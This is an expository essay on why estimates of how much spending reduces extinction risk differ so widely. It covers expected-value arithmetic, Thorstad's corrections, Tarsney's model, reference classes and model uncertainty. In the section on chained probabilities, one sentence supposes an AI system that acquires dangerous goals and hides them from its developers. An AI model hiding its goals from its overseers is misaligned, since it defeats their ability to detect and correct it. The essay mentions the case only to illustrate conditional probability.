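# Disagreement over small effects on extinction risk: how the numbers are elicited and combined, and when the gap can be closed

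## What a small effect on extinction risk is, and how it enters an expected-value calculation

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period, most often the next hundred years. Philosophers, forecasters and risk analysts publish estimates of it. Governments and charitable funders face the narrower question of how much a particular grant, law or research project would change it. The answer is nearly always very small, and estimates from people who have thought hard about the question differ by factors of a thousand or a million. This disagreement matters because billions of dollars can be involved, and the same money could go to causes with well-measured results, such as malaria prevention.

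Some of the spread in estimates disappears once everyone estimates the same event over the same period. Many writers estimate the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, and others estimate something broader still. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley's chapter in *Essays on longtermism* (2025), reports two estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: about 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, and about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. These differ by a factor of fifty because they are estimates of different events. Shulman and Thornley themselves study the risk of a "global catastrophe", which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's numbers for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a 17% risk over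 the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant.

### Baseline risk and effect on risk

The baseline risk is the probability of extinction if nobody takes the action in question and the rest of the world carries on as usual. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, read most estimates as "business as usual" figures, which apply if people keep reducing risk about as much as they do now. The action's effect on risk is the baseline minus the risk if somebody takes the action.

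People can disagree widely about the baseline risk of extinction but little about how much a project would change it, or the reverse. Suppose one person puts the baseline at 20% this century and thinks a proposed research project would have no effect on it. A second person puts the baseline at only 0.1% but thinks the project would halve it, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points. The second person has a reason to fund the project and the first doesn't, even though his baseline is two hundred times lower than hers. Conversely, two people who both put the baseline at 5% may differ a millionfold over how much a given billion dollars would change it.

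People often confuse proportional and absolute reductions in risk. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that going from 20% to 10% and going from 2% to 1% are both halvings, though the first removes ten percentage points and the second removes one. If the baseline risk is 0.1%, a proportional reduction of 1% removes a thousandth of a percentage point. Anyone who reads that "1% reduction" as a full percentage point, which is more than the entire baseline risk, overstates the reduction by a factor of a thousand.

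The effect can also be negative. Laura Duffy of the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) included this possibility in a model of twelve hypothetical $100 million projects. In her most cautious scenario, a project has a 20% chance of affecting extinction risk and, if it does, a 45% chance of increasing it. A successful project reduces the risk by 0.5 to 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. After she accounts for failure and backfire, the expected reduction is about 0.2 basis points per billion dollars.

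### The vocabulary of degrees of belief

Humans have never gone extinct, so we have no past frequency to work from, and most of the probabilities in this field are credences, or degrees of belief stated as numbers. A person might have a credence of 1 in 10 million that spending a particular billion dollars would avert a catastrophe. Her credence before she looks at a new piece of evidence is her prior.

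Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. They are useful because they make updating simple. A likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence, comes down to a multiplication:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

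Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 is 100 times more probable if the spending would work than if it would not. It would move the person who starts at 1 in 10 million to odds of about 1 to 100,000. (Odds and probabilities are nearly equal when they are this small.) In most sciences, enough evidence accumulates that the prior, or starting probability, hardly matters in the end. Beard and colleagues note that evidence about extinction is sparse, so the prior keeps much of its influence.

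The last term is the basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point, or 1 in 10,000. Funders like it because any effect a single grant could have is too small to express in whole percentage points.

### The formula, and Greaves and MacAskill's bound

Effect on risk enters the decision through a product:

expected benefit = effect on risk × value at stake

The expected-value calculation multiplies the change in the probability of extinction that an action brings about by the severity of extinction, a form familiar from risk analysis. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, and nothing else counts, then reducing its probability by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) has an expected benefit of 800,000 lives.

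The best-known small number used in this formula comes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Their paper *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) defends the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. To give an example of an action with a large enough effect, they start with the risk from AI. They think even a highly conservative assessment would give at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. On these figures, the spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, which is 1 in 100,000, or a tenth of a basis point.

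The 0.1% is better supported than the 1%. For the 0.1%, they can cite surveys, including one of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%, well above their figure. The 1% is their own judgement, and they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. "Catastrophe" here means an outcome as bad as extinction or worse, including futures where people survive under a permanent tyranny, so treating the whole 1 in 100,000 as an effect on extinction risk slightly overstates that effect.

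With that allowance made, an effect of 1 in 100,000 times 8 billion people is 80,000 expected lives saved, and $1 billion divided by 80,000 is $12,500 per life. Someone who puts the effect at 1 in 10 million gets 800 lives at $1.25 million each. A 100-fold disagreement about the effect therefore produces a 100-fold disagreement about the cost per life.

Greaves and MacAskill compare this with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000. To match bednets on present lives alone, the billion dollars would have to save 250,000 people in expectation, which requires an effect of 1 in 32,000. Their bound is about a third of that, and the sceptic's figure is about one three-hundredth of it. The same arithmetic works for their other two examples, using their figures for the risks and costs and the same 8 billion people.

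| Project | Baseline extinction risk, next 100 years | Proportional cut | Effect on risk | Cost | Expected present lives | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 1 in 15 billion | 5% | 1 in 300 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.03 | $45 billion |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 1 in 22,000 | 1% | 1 in 2.2 million | $250 billion | 3,600 | $69 million |
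| AI safety and policy | 1 in 1,000 (catastrophe as bad as extinction) | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | 80,000 | $12,500 |

The last column leaves out the value of asteroid detection and better hospitals in preventing disasters that kill a great many people without causing extinction. A calculation about nuclear war by the forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, shows how much this can matter. Lifland assumes a 40% chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, and that $25 billion would cut that chance by a proportional 1%. That comes to $1,250 per life saved, a figure that hardly depends on extinction.

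Greaves and MacAskill base their case on future lives, multiplying the reduction in extinction risk by the expected number of future people. On the smallest of their three estimates of that number, 100 trillion, the AI spending saves the equivalent of one life per dollar, while the asteroid and pandemic projects save fewer lives per dollar than bednets. The AI spending is therefore the only example that does better than bednets on all three estimates, but it also has the least data behind it. The science is firmest for asteroid detection, which has an effect about three million times smaller.

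They also scale the bound down to a single donor. If effects are proportional to money, a gift of $10,000 out of $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. (The working paper prints the total as $10 billion at this point, which would make it 1 in 100 billion. The published result fits the original $1 billion.)

### What it means to share a framework

Two parties share a framework here when both accept the expected-value formula and dispute only its inputs. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, call expected value the metric by which orthodox decision theory evaluates options under uncertainty, and many critics of large spending on extinction risk are willing to use it. Thorstad, for example, accepts standard expected utility theory, and even a view of ethics on which additional future lives add value, because he wants "to meet the pessimist on her own turf". Other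 critics attack the ethics or the decision theory behind the argument. Whether anyone should act on such small probabilities at all is a separate dispute.

People who use the same formula can still disagree about whose lives count, which is part of the value at stake. Shulman and Thornley argue for much more government spending on preventing catastrophes while counting only people alive now. Duffy counts everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years. By her estimate, a project must reduce extinction risk by about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to do ten times as much good as malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill's bound is 0.1 basis points per billion dollars, below even the 0.2 in Duffy's most cautious scenario. The unit of value can also vary. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post about people already living, measures the benefit in years of life.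 It estimates that spending $1 billion every year to lower the century's risk from 1% to 0.99% would cost an average of $9,200 per year of life saved.

The shared formula helps readers find where they disagree. A reader who rejects the figure of $12,500 a life has to reject the 0.1%, the 1% or the head count, and can say which.

### What funders would pay for a basis point

Funders often use the formula in reverse, starting with what a given reduction in risk is worth to them and then looking for projects that cost less. In November 2021, a user named Linch asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, how many dollars they would trade for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. Linch defined this risk broadly, to include any catastrophe that permanently destroyed more than half of humanity's potential.

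Linch's own answer was $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, which he reached by extrapolating backwards from a project that people had recently changed their minds about funding. Zach Stein-Perlman first asked himself what sum would comfortably buy a basis point, then whether he would take that sum away from existing organisations to get one. He would not, and his estimate fell to around $50 million. William Kiely used someone else's guess that grants for the long-term future do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health. Assuming that it costs $4,250 to save a life, he arrived at $34 million to $340 million per basis point. He called this "a wrong method (writing the bottom line first)".

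A user called Khorton valued 7 billion living people at $5,000 each, which gives $3.5 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of extinction risk. The foundation Open Philanthropy had used $200 trillion as the value of saving the world, or $20 billion per basis point. The forecaster Nuño Sempere's lower bound was $99 billion for a one-off reduction over a century and $16 trillion for a reduction in every year of it, so the choice of period alone raised his lower bound about 160-fold.

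In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a later review of the exercise, Sempere thinks the answers mixed up three questions: what saving the world is worth, what price would make it as good a buy as global health work, and how cheaply a funder can buy a basis point of risk reduction. He gives the example of his headphones, which are worth at least $6,000 to him, but he can buy excellent ones for under $500, so it would be silly to pay more. For someone choosing between projects that all reduce existential risk, only the third question matters.

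Sempere's own thresholds follow from that. At the low end, he divides the money available to the field, $3 billion to $15 billion, by the total risk, which he puts at 7% to 30%. This averages $5.4 million per basis point, and he thinks a funder should eagerly take a project at that price. At the high end, he imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. That gives about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive. Greaves and MacAskill's bound works out at $10 billion per basis point, so he would reject a project that did no better than that. However, they offer the figure as a lower bound on cost-effectiveness and expect the true value to be better.

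These prices are sums people would pay if they knew the effect on risk, not measurements of that effect, and several were inferred from grants that people already liked. People have still used them as benchmarks. The charity evaluator SoGive collected the answers in *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism*, found a median central estimate of $1 billion, and proposed the equivalent, £750 million per basis point, as a tentative standard for recommending charities. Linch had by then added a warning that the numbers were off the cuff, and that building on them could start an information cascade, in which people copy one another's figures and take the agreement for evidence. According to Sempere, at least one later set of prices, in an unpublished document by Thomas Kwa, works backwards from Linch's estimate.

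## Why people who accept the same formula put different numbers into it

The expected-value formula has only two terms, the effect on risk and the value at stake, but people reach both by multiplying smaller guesses together. A full calculation has five inputs:

- the baseline risk
- the share of that risk that any effort could remove, however much money went into it
- the part of that share that one more unit of effort removes, such as the next billion dollars
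- how long the benefit lasts before some other disaster cancels it
- the size of the future it protects, for example in lives per century

Greaves and MacAskill's 1% figure for AI spending combines an estimate of how much of the risk can be removed with an estimate of how much the next billion dollars would remove, so a critic who rejects the figure may disagree with either estimate.

Suppose two people differ by a factor of three on every input.

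| Input | Higher guess | Lower guess |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk this century | 3% | 1% |
| Share that any effort could remove | 30% | 10% |
| Part of that share removed by the next $1 billion | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Centuries the benefit lasts | 3 | 1 |
| Lives per century | 24 billion | 8 billion |
| **Expected lives saved** | **1,944,000** | **8,000** |
| **Cost per life** | **$514** | **$125,000** |

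The disagreement in any single row looks minor, but a factor of three on each of five inputs multiplies to a factor of 243. By the bednet benchmark of $4,000 per life saved, one of these people should fund the project and the other shouldn't. If they differed by a factor of ten on each input, their results would differ by a factor of 100,000.

The gap reaches 243-fold only if one person is higher on every row. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, they would usually partly cancel, and the final gap would be only threefold about 63% of the time and 243-fold about 6% of the time. So when people end up a thousandfold or a millionfold apart, it is probably because one of them is higher on every input or because they disagree enormously about one or two.

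People can disagree enormously about a project's effect because they disagree about whether it raises or lowers extinction risk. Thorstad reports that Toby Ord thinks research on deflecting asteroids would be a bad idea, because mining companies and armies would use the technology too, and Ord thinks they are more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Someone could accept every astronomical fact about the baseline risk and still think that this research would increase it.

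The other is over how long the benefit lasts, where published figures run from about five centuries to 100 billion.

### Why a higher baseline may not help the case

Thorstad shows that reducing extinction risk is not more valuable in a more dangerous century, though it seems obvious that it would be, in a simple model he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. The model assumes that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, that each century carries the same extinction risk, r, and that extinction ends all value. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v at a risk of 20% and 999v at 0.1%.

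Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a proportion f and leaves later centuries alone. It raises the chance of getting through this century by f × r. Getting through is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

and the risk cancels out. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20% or at 2%. A pessimist has more risk to remove, but also expects less of a future afterwards, and the two offset each other exactly. If the project removes a fixed percentage point instead of a fixed proportion, pessimism makes matters worse: the point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%.

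These values rise if each century is worth more than the last, but they rise far more for people who think the risk is low. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% proportional cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the present century at a risk of 20% per century, and about 50,000 times at 0.2%. If all centuries are equally valuable, even a 10% cut in the risk of every century, which would be hard for any project today to achieve, is worth only five-ninths of a century to someone who puts the risk at 20%.

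The five inputs are not independent. Anyone who raises the baseline risk for all centuries also has to lower their estimate of the future's size. A calculation that takes a high risk from one author and a vast future from another is therefore pessimistic about survival in one input and optimistic about it in the other.

### The time of perils

A pessimist can avoid this result by denying that the risk stays constant. According to the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. On this view, new technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself, and if we learn to manage it, a long and safe future follows.

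With N dangerous centuries, counting this one, the gain from a project is roughly

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × value of the safe era

The first two factors are the extra chance of surviving this century, as before. The third is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. The last is about one century's value divided by the later per-century risk, so it can be very large. Thorstad calculates what a 10% proportional cut is worth, in centuries of human life, if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes:

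| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(He writes that a later risk of 0.1% gives 160, but his formula gives 16.) Two people who agree on a 20% baseline, and on what the project does to it, can differ here by a factor of 1,600. A pessimist needs the danger to be short and the safety afterwards to be nearly complete, and believing that the present is unusually dangerous doesn't establish either.

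One reason to expect the risk to fall so far is that humanity may grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad thinks this explanation lacks detail, and tries to quantify one kind of wisdom, international unity. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect. That is a large improvement, but he thinks the pessimist needs one that is orders of magnitude larger.

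Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that risk will eventually fall, and Thorstad considers this the best of the arguments he examines. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a sensible society moves workers and research into safety. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. But consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. The result also depends on society dividing its resources in the best possible way, although countries tend to leave global public goods for others to pay for.

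Ord puts the total risk this century at 1 in 6 and all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000. Space settlement would therefore barely change the total by protecting against asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Thorstad sets aside one further argument, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. He says, reasonably, that it raises too many questions for one paper. But many people who worry about AI would rely mainly on this argument, so his doubts about the other three may do little to change their minds.

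### Thorstad's corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that leading estimates rest on a confusion between cumulative and per-century risk, leave out other sources of extinction, and assume that the population will stay near the largest size the environment can support.

His example of the confusion over cumulative risk is a claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives. He concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is worth at least 100 million lives. The multiplication works only if the cut adds 1 in 100 million to the chance of surviving the whole billion years, which is 10 million centuries. At a constant risk r per century, humanity survives them all with probability (1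 − r)^10,000,000. For that to be even 1 in 100 million,

r ≤ ln(100,000,000) ÷ 10,000,000 = 18.4 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 1.8 in a million

Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, but the difference is unimportant because both figures are about 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20%. The seemingly tiny reduction would require making every century for a billion years almost perfectly safe.

This is correct for someone who believes in a constant risk. But someone else might give humanity a 10% chance of lasting the billion years if it gets through this century. For her, cutting this century's risk by 1 in 10 million adds 1 in 100 million to the chance of long survival, even if the risk in later centuries stays the same. Whether Bostrom's reduction is tiny or gigantic therefore depends on what one already believes about those later centuries.

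Background risk is the risk of extinction from everything the project does not address. Thorstad adds it to a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie about biological catastrophes. They consider spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by a proportional 1%, the same cost and cut as in Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic example. They take the stakes to be 10 billion people living for a million years, or 10^16 life-years. Three methods of estimating the number of biological catastrophes per century give three ranges for the cost of a life-year. Thorstad keeps their other inputs and adds a total extinction risk of 20% or 1% per century. He also assumes that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, reasoning that nobody today can do much about the risk in distant centuries.

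| Estimate of biological catastrophes per century | Original cost per life-year | 20% total risk, cut in every century | 20% total risk, cut this century only | 1% total risk, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
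| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

(His tables show $5.00 instead of $0.50 and $13 instead of $25, but his formulas give the figures above.) He compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health programmes. All three original ranges are at least partly below $100. In the last two columns, only the highest estimate of biological risk gives a cost below $100, and only if total risk is 1%.

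Adding background risk raises costs mainly for the pessimist, while confining the cut in risk to this century matters more for the optimist. When the cut applies in every century, the benefit is proportional to 1/r², where r is the total risk per century. For the optimist, who puts r at 1%, 1/r² is 10,000. This equals the number of centuries in a million years, so adding background risk leaves the original costs almost unchanged. For the pessimist, who puts r at 20%, it is 25, and costs rise 400-fold. Confining the cut to this century then multiplies costs by 1/r, which is 5 for the pessimist and 100 for the optimist. The two corrections together raise the pessimist's costs 2,000-fold and the optimist's 100-fold, and most of the optimist's increase comes from a judgement about how long today's spending can keep reducing risk.

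The population correction concerns how many people will live in the future. Estimates such as Greaves and MacAskill's 100 trillion come from multiplying the number of people the Earth can support by the time humanity might last. Demographers, however, expect the population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Extending that trend, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing drives humanity extinct. One objection is that high-fertility groups will eventually make up most of the population. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too and that children only partly inherit their parents' norms, though he admits that such long-run projections are uncertain.

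In Greaves and MacAskill's AI example, saving a future life costs a dollar, assuming 100 trillion future lives. Correcting that number to 20 to 30 billion raises the cost to $3,300 to $5,000, about the same as saving a life with bednets. The correction turns an overwhelming advantage over bednets into a rough tie, even if everyone's views about AI stay the same.

### Tarsney's model, and the replies to Thorstad

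In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2019) treats persistence, meaning how long an effect lasts, as the main unknown. He compares two ways of giving away $1 million. Cash transfers to very poor people produce 3,000 quality-adjusted life years (each equal to one year in full health), while research on pandemics slightly raises the chance that civilisation survives. The effect of the research may fade, so that a grant changes the probability that humanity is around in a hundred years but hardly changes it for a million years from now.

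The fading comes from what Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, later events that wipe out the difference a project made. A later version of the paper raises the benchmark to 10,000 life years from public health programmes, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that version divides nullifying events into negative and positive. A later extinction is the obvious negative case. A positive event would bring about the good outcome even if the project had failed.

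Tarsney sets this fading against two possible futures. In one, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. In the other, it spreads through space, and the value of civilisation grows with the cube of time, like the volume of an expanding sphere. Thorstad calculates that if humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light, the long-term grant is better than the benchmark when extinction risk is below 1.34% per century. If settlers need a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, the limit drops to 0.145%. The limit is nearly ten times lower because expansion is twenty times slower, which divides the value of the settled region by 8,000. But that value also rises with the fourth power of any fall in risk, so a tenfold lower risk more than makes up for the slower expansion.

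Tarsney accounts for uncertainty about the true rate of these events as well as about which picture is right. Including uncertainty about the rate generally favours long-term work. If humanity stays on Earth, and someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century, the expected length of the future is the average of 5 and 1,000 centuries, or about 500. Nearly all of the expected value comes from the possibility that the risk is 0.1%. Averaging the two risks first would give about 10% per century and wrongly suggest a future of ten centuries.

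Tarsney therefore concludes that the case for long-term work looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. But he adds that, on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on "minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs", and not everyone is willing to act on those.

Thorstad's critics use the same averaging against him. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that the corrections lower expected value by only a few orders of magnitude, which is too little to matter if there is a real chance that humanity reaches a state of almost no risk. The biorisk table supports the claim about the size of the corrections, since they raise costs by a factor of 100 to 2,000. That is enough to reverse the comparison with global health if the future lasts a million years, but far too little if it might hold 10^36 people. This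 leaves open how large the chance of near-total safety has to be.

Another reply is that a constant risk per century does not fit some dangers. Humanity faces asteroids and nuclear war every century while they remain possible, but it may face the creation of superintelligent AI only once. If that event carries a 50% risk of extinction and nothing threatens us afterwards, humanity has a 50% chance of a very long future. Someone who instead enters 50% as the risk per century will calculate a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 of surviving ten centuries. But nuclear weapons were also invented only once, and the risk they created has not gone away. Dangerous AI systems might be a permanent risk in the same way.

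People on the forums where this debate takes place do not seem to consider it settled. Two years after the paper on moral mathematics appeared, Mathers (2025) was still asking *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*.

### Which way the chain runs

The baseline estimate also depends on whether the estimator lists what must go wrong or what must go right. Suppose extinction requires five steps, each with a 30% chance. Multiplying gives 0.3^5, or 0.24%. Now suppose survival requires five conditions, each with an 80% chance. All five hold with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of extinction. The individual guesses look moderate in both cases, but the answers differ by a factor of about 280.

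In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, a participant identified as Teshi named these two habits. Teshi, who belonged to the group worried about AI, wrote that the sceptics tended to treat extinction "as a conjunctive scenario", in which every event on a list had to happen, and called this style of reasoning "*default-success*". Teshi and many others in the worried group reasoned instead that "for humans to *not* go extinct, events X, Y, Z need to happen", which Teshi called "*default-failure*".

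Both calculations multiply the probabilities as if the steps were independent. They should instead use the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, which can be very different. For example, an AI system that has acquired dangerous goals and hidden them from its developers is probably also better than average at acquiring resources. If the first step towards extinction has a 30% chance and each later step has a 60% chance given the earlier ones, the total is 3.9%, sixteen times the original answer. On the survival side, suppose the first condition has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance given the earlier ones. The chance of failure then falls from 67% to 35%. These changes shrink the gap between the two answers from 280-fold to ninefold, although the first guess in each chain is the same.

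If either all of the steps happen or none do, the two chains give 30% and 20%, and the person reasoning from default-success now has the higher number.

Each step towards extinction can also make the next one less likely. Several sceptics in the study expected this because they thought people would react to early signs of danger. If they are right, 0.24% is too high. Anyone defending either chain has to give conditional probabilities, and few people do this when they list steps in conversation.

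The lists may be incomplete. A chain of events describes one route to extinction, and there may be others whose probabilities need to be added. A listed condition for survival may be unnecessary because something else would save us. Adding items also changes the answer if people keep giving each one the same comfortable probability. Five conditions at 80% each leave a 33% chance of survival, and ten leave 11%.

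People also disagree about the possibilities that nobody has listed. A sceptic called Blake thought the world was so complicated that events would probably not follow any theory of catastrophe. A worried participant called Wesley accepted the complexity but asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" If we cannot predict what will happen, he argued, it is odd to assume that humans do well in 99% of the unpredicted cases. Blake could reply that humans have already come through many unpredicted events, and the two would then be disagreeing about which past cases to count.

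### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a starting probability. The sceptics could point to humanity's own record of hundreds of thousands of years without extinction. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for events that have never happened, divides one by the number of trials plus two. If each century is a trial and there have been 2,000 of them, the chance of extinction in the next century is about 0.05%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group started instead from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans spread across the continents and large mammals died out on most of them. If a third of the species in that class went extinct, the starting probability is 33%, more than 600 times higher.

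Evidence does not easily remove a difference this large, even when both sides interpret it the same way. Suppose they see something that they agree is ten times more probable if AI is going to destroy humanity than if it isn't. The sceptic moves from 0.05% to 0.5%, and the worried person from 33% to 83%.

Each class has an obvious defect. Humanity's record contains no century in which anything more intelligent than a human existed. The large mammals did not design the species that displaced them, and could not regulate it. Both groups in the study knew this. They accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

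The length of the period matters as well. Blake compared forecasting extinction by 2100 to predicting that a car will crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. This treats the century as an ordinary part of a long history, which makes a low starting point reasonable. Wesley pictured the same car accelerating with its pedal stuck, because he thinks the period was chosen for the unusual things happening in it. He drew the modest lesson that when several defensible reference classes give such different starting points, nobody should begin with extreme confidence in any of them.

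### Differences that are only verbal

Some estimates, like Ord's two figures for nuclear war, differ only because they answer different questions. The period covered can make a large difference, even between one person's estimates. Blake put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.2%, and on another forecasting platform gave 4% for extinction by 2200. The questions also asked about different outcomes, but a reader who saw only the two numbers might think they came from two people who disagreed.

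People also estimate the probability of different events. Ord's 1 in 6 was for existential catastrophe, the median of 19% from a 2008 conference in Oxford was for extinction, and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% was for the collapse of civilisation. Thorstad lists all three to show how pessimistic some experts are. The word "collapse" can itself mean different things. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse as unrecoverable only if the world's population stayed below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Most readers would call a war that killed most people and set civilisation back by five centuries a collapse, but it would not count as unrecoverable under this definition.

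The difference between total and marginal effort is harder to spot. Suppose the world spends $50 billion on AI safety and thereby lowers the risk from 10% to 5%. On average, each billion lowers the risk by ten basis points. The early billions probably paid for the most promising work, so the last one might have lowered it by only one basis point. Two people can therefore both be right when one says that safety research halves the risk and the other says that another billion would do almost nothing.

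The same ambiguity affects the baseline. Some sceptics in the study pointed out that the more people worry about AI, the more they will do to make it safe, so a low forecast may partly reflect other people's high ones. Someone who includes that response will give a lower figure than someone who estimates the risk as if nobody would act, even if they agree about how dangerous the technology is and how well the response will work.

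## Whether doubt about a model puts a floor under a tiny probability

Someone who puts the effect of a billion dollars at 1 in 10 billion may have made a mistake on the way to that figure, and the chance of a mistake is surely higher than 1 in 10 billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for catastrophes this thought should push many tiny probabilities up. When scientists calculate that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance, they have calculated its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. The overall probability also has to cover the case where it isn't:

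P(X) = P(X given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given an unsound argument) × P(unsound)

Suppose scientists calculate a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, and their argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is still only 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound then adds about 1 in a billion to the risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they were wrong.

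The correction matters only for very small probabilities. If the scientists had said 10%, it might give 10.001%. Ord and colleagues accept that doubt could just as well lower an ordinary probability as raise it, but a probability of 1 in a billion can fall only slightly and can rise a great deal. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the original figure should stand, the remaining 10% gives about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

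A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. One statistical model suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though lives depend on it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they left the reactions of the bomb's lithium-7 out of their model.

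### The particle colliders

Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One version concerned strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists put the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they were estimating.

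Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Part of the case was that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in nature without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the stars we can see. But the Earth's own survival is weak evidence, since nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got a bound of less than 1 in a trillion per year. This episode shows that experts can miss a serious gap, but the corrected bound was lower than the original one.

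The worry about the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was that it might create black holes. Physicists never published odds of a disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis of the case, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. Nobody could sensibly hold that as a final credence, because they would have to be near-certain, to dozens of decimal places, that the physics contained no relevant mistake.

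Ord and colleagues ask instead what would have to be true for the risk to be acceptable. If the world would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to claim this without a further argument.

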